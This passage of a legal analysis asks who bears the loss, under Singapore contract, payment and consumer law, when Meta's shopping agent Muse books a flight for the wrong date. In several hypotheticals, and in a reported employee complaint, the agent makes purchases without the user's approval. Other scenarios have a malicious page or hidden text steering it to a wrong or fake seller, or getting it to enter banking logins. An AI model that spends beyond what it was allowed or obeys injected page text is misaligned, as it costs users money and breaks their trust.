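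Neither side knew about the trades when the programs made them, so the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known. It asked whether, when he wrote the software, he knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader would accept such a price, and whether he was trying to exploit that. The trial judge had found that he mainly wanted to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and the defence failed.

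The majority also took into account anything the programmer, or the person running the software, learned before the contract was made. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* points out that the trial court had considered only what the programmer knew when he wrote the software. Without this change, a trader could discover that a program was profiting from other people's errors, leave it running and still claim to have known nothing.

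The ticket buyer is better placed than Quoine in one respect, because the mistake is about the travel date, which is clearly a term of the contract. The majority thought Quoine's customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, which wasn't a term of their contracts. But the buyer would still have to show that the airline knew of the mistake or should have known. That would probably be hard, because the airline built its system to sell seats on every date and many people want to fly on 3 May.

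A buyer whose agent followed a malicious page has the same difficulty. The majority said that when a party accepts an offer because a third person told them something false, the contract stands if the party making the offer neither knew of the falsehood nor took part in it. Here the malicious page supplied the falsehood and the airline knew nothing about it. The result would be different if the attacker had set up a fake airline site, because the attacker couldn't enforce a contract obtained by fraud.

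### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the United Kingdom's Supreme Court, disagreed with the other four judges. He thought it made little sense to search for a programmer's knowledge of trades that no human had considered. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the circumstances. Because he thought such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades.

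The majority considered a similar approach artificial, because the traders had chosen to let their programs make contracts without a person checking them first. That argument is stronger for professional traders, who choose automation for its speed, than for someone planning a holiday.

Mance's approach would cover errors that are obvious from the order. If Muse booked the same passenger on two flights to Tokyo leaving at the same hour, any airline employee who saw the bookings would suspect a mistake. The approach wouldn't help the buyer of a single ticket for 3 May, because that order looks ordinary.

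### Does the reasoning fit a language model?

The majority was writing about deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input and generally do only what a programmer programmed them to do. Muse's language model usually chooses its next token with some randomness, so the same request can lead to different bookings. Removing the randomness wouldn't solve the legal problem, because nobody at Meta decided that "5/3" should mean 3 May. Meta's engineers could say little about why Muse chose a particular flight, whereas B2C2's programmer could explain why he had chosen 10 bitcoin.

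This difference matters less than it might seem for the Tokyo ticket, because the legal test is what the party who wasn't mistaken knew. That party is the airline, and its booking system is ordinary software of the kind the court had in mind.

The difference matters more when the seller makes the mistake. Suppose the airline lists the S$1,200 seat for S$12 and Muse buys it. If the user approved the price, a court can ask what the user thought when they saw it, since the majority was willing to consider the knowledge of the person running the program. But if the user had only given Muse general permission to buy bargains, and the model's working included a note that the fare looked like an error, it is unclear whether that note would count as the user's knowledge, Meta's, or nobody's. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* focuses on systems like this,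 which act with no human in the loop.

The test has critics even for deterministic programs. The majority quoted an article by Low and Mik, who thought it unrealistic to expect a programmer to have known about a future mistake. The majority replied that the programmer only needs to have foreseen the type of mistake. That works for a program that does one thing, but Meta's engineers can foresee that Muse will meet almost every type of pricing error somewhere, so that foresight is little help in judging any one purchase. *Algorithmic Contracts* makes the broader point that the court was adapting rules designed for agreements between two humans.

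One phrase in the judgment may help a user whose Muse bought a ticket without permission. The majority said the traders were content to abide by what their programs did, at least while the programs stayed within their "programmed parameters". A purchase that Muse was supposed to get the user's approval for is arguably outside those parameters. But B2C2's software had stayed within its limits, so the court didn't have to decide who bears the loss when a program exceeds its limits.

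### Changing the ticket

If the contract stands, changing the flight is usually the cheapest remedy. Some non-refundable tickets still allow date changes. If the airline charges S$150 for a change and the March flight costs S$100 more, the loss falls from S$1,200 to S$250. The airline may also refund some airport taxes if the passenger doesn't fly.

Some airlines let customers cancel free of charge soon after booking. Singapore has no general cooling-off period for online purchases, so free cancellation depends on the fare conditions, and also on the travel site's conditions if Muse booked through one. The user should call the airline before disputing the purchase with Meta, because the options tend to become fewer and more expensive as the flight approaches.

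### Can the user dispute the card payment?

In a chargeback, a bank reverses a card payment for a reason the card network allows, such as fraud, a duplicate charge or goods that never arrived. None of the usual reasons fits a ticket the user approved, since the airline charged the right amount and is willing to fly the passenger on 3 May.

A user who never approved the purchase can tell the bank that the payment was unauthorised, but the claim will probably fail if the user confirmed the payment with a code or in the banking app. The confirmation screen typically shows the shop and the amount but not the travel date, so a careful person could approve S$1,200 without learning that the flight was in May.

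If nobody confirmed the payment, the bank may still argue that the customer gave Muse the card. The banks' code of practice generally limits a cardholder's loss to S$100 after a card is lost or stolen, unless the cardholder committed fraud or was grossly negligent. The code wasn't written for customers who deliberately store a card with an agent. A customer who disagrees with the bank's decision can take the dispute to the Financial Industry Disputes Resolution Centre.

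A chargeback works best against a fake seller. If hidden text sends Muse to an imitation airline site that takes S$1,200 and issues no ticket, the user can dispute the charge for non-delivery without having to prove what Muse had permission to do.

### The rules on unauthorised payments and scams

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, has E-Payments User Protection Guidelines for banks and the larger payment wallets. The guidelines cover electronic payments from personal accounts, including PayNow transfers, but their rules on dividing losses exclude credit, charge and debit cards. A user who let Muse pay by card would therefore get little protection from them, and the card contract and the banks' code would matter more.

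The guidelines treat a payment as unauthorised if someone made it without the account user's knowledge and consent. If an outsider caused the payment and the customer did nothing wrong, the customer shouldn't bear a loss of up to S$1,000, which is less than the Tokyo ticket costs. A customer whose recklessness was the main cause can be liable for the whole loss. Giving an agent a bank login could well count as reckless, since the guidelines tell people to protect their access codes.

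It is doubtful that a purchase is unauthorised in this sense if the user empowered the agent that made it. A user who approved a purchase for the wrong date consented to the payment, even though they misunderstood what they were buying. If Muse paid without asking, the user can argue that they consented only to purchases they approved. The bank can reply that setting up Muse to pay amounted to consent, and that the bank could not see the limits on Muse. The user's reading of "consent" seems fairer, but it would make banks pay for failures in software they don't control.

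Under the guidelines, banks should also help recover money that a customer has sent to the wrong recipient. Muse paid the right airline for the wrong flight, so that part doesn't apply.

The Shared Responsibility Framework, which took effect in December 2024, is narrower still. MAS and IMDA designed it for phishing, in which a scammer imitates a real organisation, tricks a person into entering their login details on a fake website and uses them to take money from the account. The bank bears the loss if it failed in a specified duty, such as sending an alert about the payment. If the bank met its duties but the telecom company failed to block scam messages, the telecom company pays. Otherwise the customer bears the loss, but can still complain in the usual ways.

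The framework leaves out payments that a victim approved, even if a scammer deceived them. It therefore wouldn't cover a malicious page that steered Muse into buying a real flight. A fake page that got Muse to enter its user's banking login would come closer to being covered. That scam would resemble phishing except that it deceived Muse, and the framework is written for scams that deceive a person. MAS could clarify this without new legislation, because both sets of rules are guidelines.

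### Link's refunds and purchase protections

Link, Stripe's digital wallet, offers more help than an ordinary card, but very little of that help would be available to this buyer. Stripe is inconsistent about who can use Link with an agent. Link says users in Singapore, the United States, Canada, Mexico and Japan can connect one, but Stripe tells developers that only American and Canadian customers can make agent payments. When Stripe announced Link's connection with Muse, it was for US consumers. Someone with a Singapore account may therefore be able to use Link with another agent but not yet with Muse.

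Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026), which took effect on 20 October, make customers responsible for an agent's purchases, even if those purchases result from "bugs, hallucinations and/or misinterpretations" or differ from the customer's instructions. The exception is a technical failure by Stripe. Customers approve only the amount of a payment, so they bear the loss if the total is correct but the date is wrong.

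Link may still refund some payments. It says these include duplicate charges, charges made after the customer has disconnected the agent, and payments made without the customer's biometric approval (a fingerprint, face scan or passkey). The customer must apply within 120 days, and Link pays at most US$500 per transaction. An unapproved Tokyo ticket might qualify, but the user would recover only part of the S$1,200 because of that limit. If the agent chose the wrong product, Link won't review the request and sends the customer to the company behind the agent, which for Muse is Meta.

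Meta advertised separate, free insurance at the American launch, covering damaged or lost items, price drops and returns on eligible purchases. Stripe's *Link Purchase Protections* (2026) limits claims to residents of the United States, and limits the special cover for Muse to purchases made there. The scheme is for physical goods and digital subscriptions, so an air ticket probably wouldn't qualify even in America. Outside insurers provide the cover, and Stripe has no duty to pay if they refuse a claim.

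### What do Meta's own terms allow?

A user can also ask Meta to pay. Under Meta's *Terms of Service*, the contract for Facebook and other Meta products is with Meta Platforms, Inc., the American parent, unless Meta expressly applies separate terms. Any terms that people accept when they sign up for Muse would take precedence.

Meta's general terms offer its products "as is" and exclude liability for indirect and consequential losses as far as the law allows, according to ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability*. ConductAtlas finds such clauses at 287 of the 352 platforms it tracks. The exclusion of indirect loss may not apply to the ticket itself, because paying for the wrong thing is a direct loss. It is more likely to apply to a hotel room in Tokyo that the user can't use, or work the user misses. Meta would rely on the "as is" term to resist paying for the ticket.

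Meta has gone further with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It bought the network and then changed the terms to make human users solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do, as AiNews' *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* reports. Those terms don't apply to Muse, but they suggest the position Meta might take in a dispute over a ticket.

### A claim in contract

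If Meta's promise that Muse always asks before a purchase is part of the user's contract, Meta breaches that contract when Muse buys a ticket without approval. Meta could argue that its launch statement was publicity and that only the terms in the app are binding, but the promise was specific and an obvious reason to trust Muse with a card.

If the user approved the wrong date, the claim is much weaker, because the user received an approval request and Muse had warned new users to review its work. The user's best argument would depend on what the request showed. "Tokyo, Monday 3 May 2027, S$1,200" gives the user a fair chance to catch the mistake, while "Tokyo, 5/3, S$1,200" repeats the ambiguity that caused it.

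A court might also find an implied duty to provide the service with reasonable care. Free-tier users would first have to show that they have a contract, which normally requires each side to give something of value. Their agreement to Meta's terms and the data they let Meta use may be enough. Subscribers wouldn't have this problem because they pay for the service.

### Can Meta exclude its liability?

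The Unfair Contract Terms Act would let the user challenge Meta's disclaimers. When a company deals with consumers or uses its own standard terms, it can rely on a clause excluding liability for breach of contract only if the clause is reasonable. The same test applies to clauses that exclude liability for financial loss caused by negligence. Meta would have to prove that its clause was reasonable.

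It seems reasonable for a user to bear the loss if they approved a clearly displayed date, since checking it would have taken a few seconds. Applying "as is" to a purchase that Muse made without asking is much harder to justify, because the user had no chance to prevent it. Meta could point out that the service was free, which might justify limiting what it pays. It would be harder to justify excluding all liability for something it said Muse wouldn't do.

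Meta might also choose the law of another place, such as California. Even then, the Act can protect a consumer who lives in Singapore and took the main steps to make the contract there. But the user would still need to bring the claim against an American company and then enforce any award.

### Fair trading and negligence

The Consumer Protection (Fair Trading) Act lets consumers sue over unfair practices, which include misleading them about what a service does. They can claim up to S$30,000 and normally have two years to sue. The Act isn't limited to paid services, and a company can't contract out of it.

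Meta's statement that Muse "always" asks for approval is the obvious one to challenge. A single unapproved purchase might be an isolated fault that leaves the statement otherwise accurate. The case against Meta would be considerably stronger if Meta knew that Muse sometimes bought things without approval and kept making the promise. The employee's complaint about an unapproved Airbnb booking gives reason to ask what Meta knew, although the cause of that booking is unclear.

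The user could also sue in negligence. Since *Spandeck v DSTA* in 2007, Singapore courts have used one test for whether a duty of care exists, which asks whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the parties' relationship was close enough, and whether policy reasons count against a duty. The claim wouldn't fail just because the user lost only money and the ticket caused no injury or property damage. Meta can easily foresee that an agent will sometimes book the wrong flight, and it invites users to depend on Muse.

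It would be harder to show that Meta was careless. Even a well-designed agent makes some mistakes, so one wrong ticket would be weaker evidence than approval requests that left dates ambiguous. For the malicious page, the court would ask whether Meta's safeguards were reasonable, much as the PDPC would under the PDPA's security duty. The court could reduce the award if the user had been careless.

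For a S$1,200 claim, the Small Claims Tribunals are more realistic than an ordinary lawsuit. They hear claims of up to S$20,000, or S$30,000 if both sides agree, and the parties appear without lawyers. It could still be difficult to bring Meta's American parent before them. Complaining to Meta is free, and a screenshot of any approval request would help.

### Proposals for reform

The most relevant proposal is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted in 2024. It has no force in a country until that country enacts it. Under the Model Law, an automated system's actions count as those of the person who uses it, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. An optional rule prevents the other party from relying on an action if that party knew or should have known that the user couldn't reasonably have expected the action.

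Singapore would be a natural candidate to adopt the model law, since its Electronic Transactions Act already implements two earlier UN texts. The model law would settle whose order an unapproved purchase is, and its optional rule would bring Singapore closer to Mance's dissent. Sellers could object that the optional rule makes automated sales less certain. Consumers could object that the model law does little about the company that built the agent. Even under the model law, the user would still be left with the ticket, because the airline couldn't have known that the user wanted 5 March.

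The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 was meant to make claims against AI companies easier. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence from the company, which would matter a great deal to someone trying to prove that Muse never asked for approval. In some cases, it would also have let courts presume that the company's fault had caused the harm. Industry groups argued that Europe already had enough rules, and the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, which disappointed consumer groups. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, cover software, but they compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for money wasted on a ticket.

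IMDA's May discussion paper on legal responsibility for agents doesn't appear to have led to a bill. The payments industry may settle some of these questions first. Visa has a programme in Singapore with 13 banks and fintech partners to prepare for payments by agents. Dispute rules that give users a refund when they hadn't approved a purchase would help them sooner than a test case would.

Parliament could also make the agent's provider refund any purchase for which it can't produce a record of the user's approval. Some users would falsely deny having approved purchases, but Muse already keeps the records needed to check their claims. The cost might lead providers to offer less in their free agents. But only the provider can make sure the agent asks for approval every time, so it seems right for the provider to pay when the agent fails to ask.

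Until then, the likely outcomes for the Tokyo ticket are these:

| What happened | Who probably bears the loss | Best remedy | How settled is the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approved the wrong date | The user | Change the ticket under the airline's rules. Claim from Meta if the approval request was unclear. | Fairly settled between user and airline; untested against Meta |
| Muse bought the ticket without approval | The user at first, but Meta if the user can prove that Muse didn't ask | Ask Meta for a refund, dispute the card payment, then consider a small claim | Unsettled, both on whether the contract binds the user and on whether the payment was authorised |
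| A malicious page misled Muse into booking a real flight | The user, unless Meta's safeguards were unreasonably weak | Change the ticket and complain to Meta. A chargeback is more promising if the seller was fake. | Fairly settled between user and airline; largely untested against Meta |
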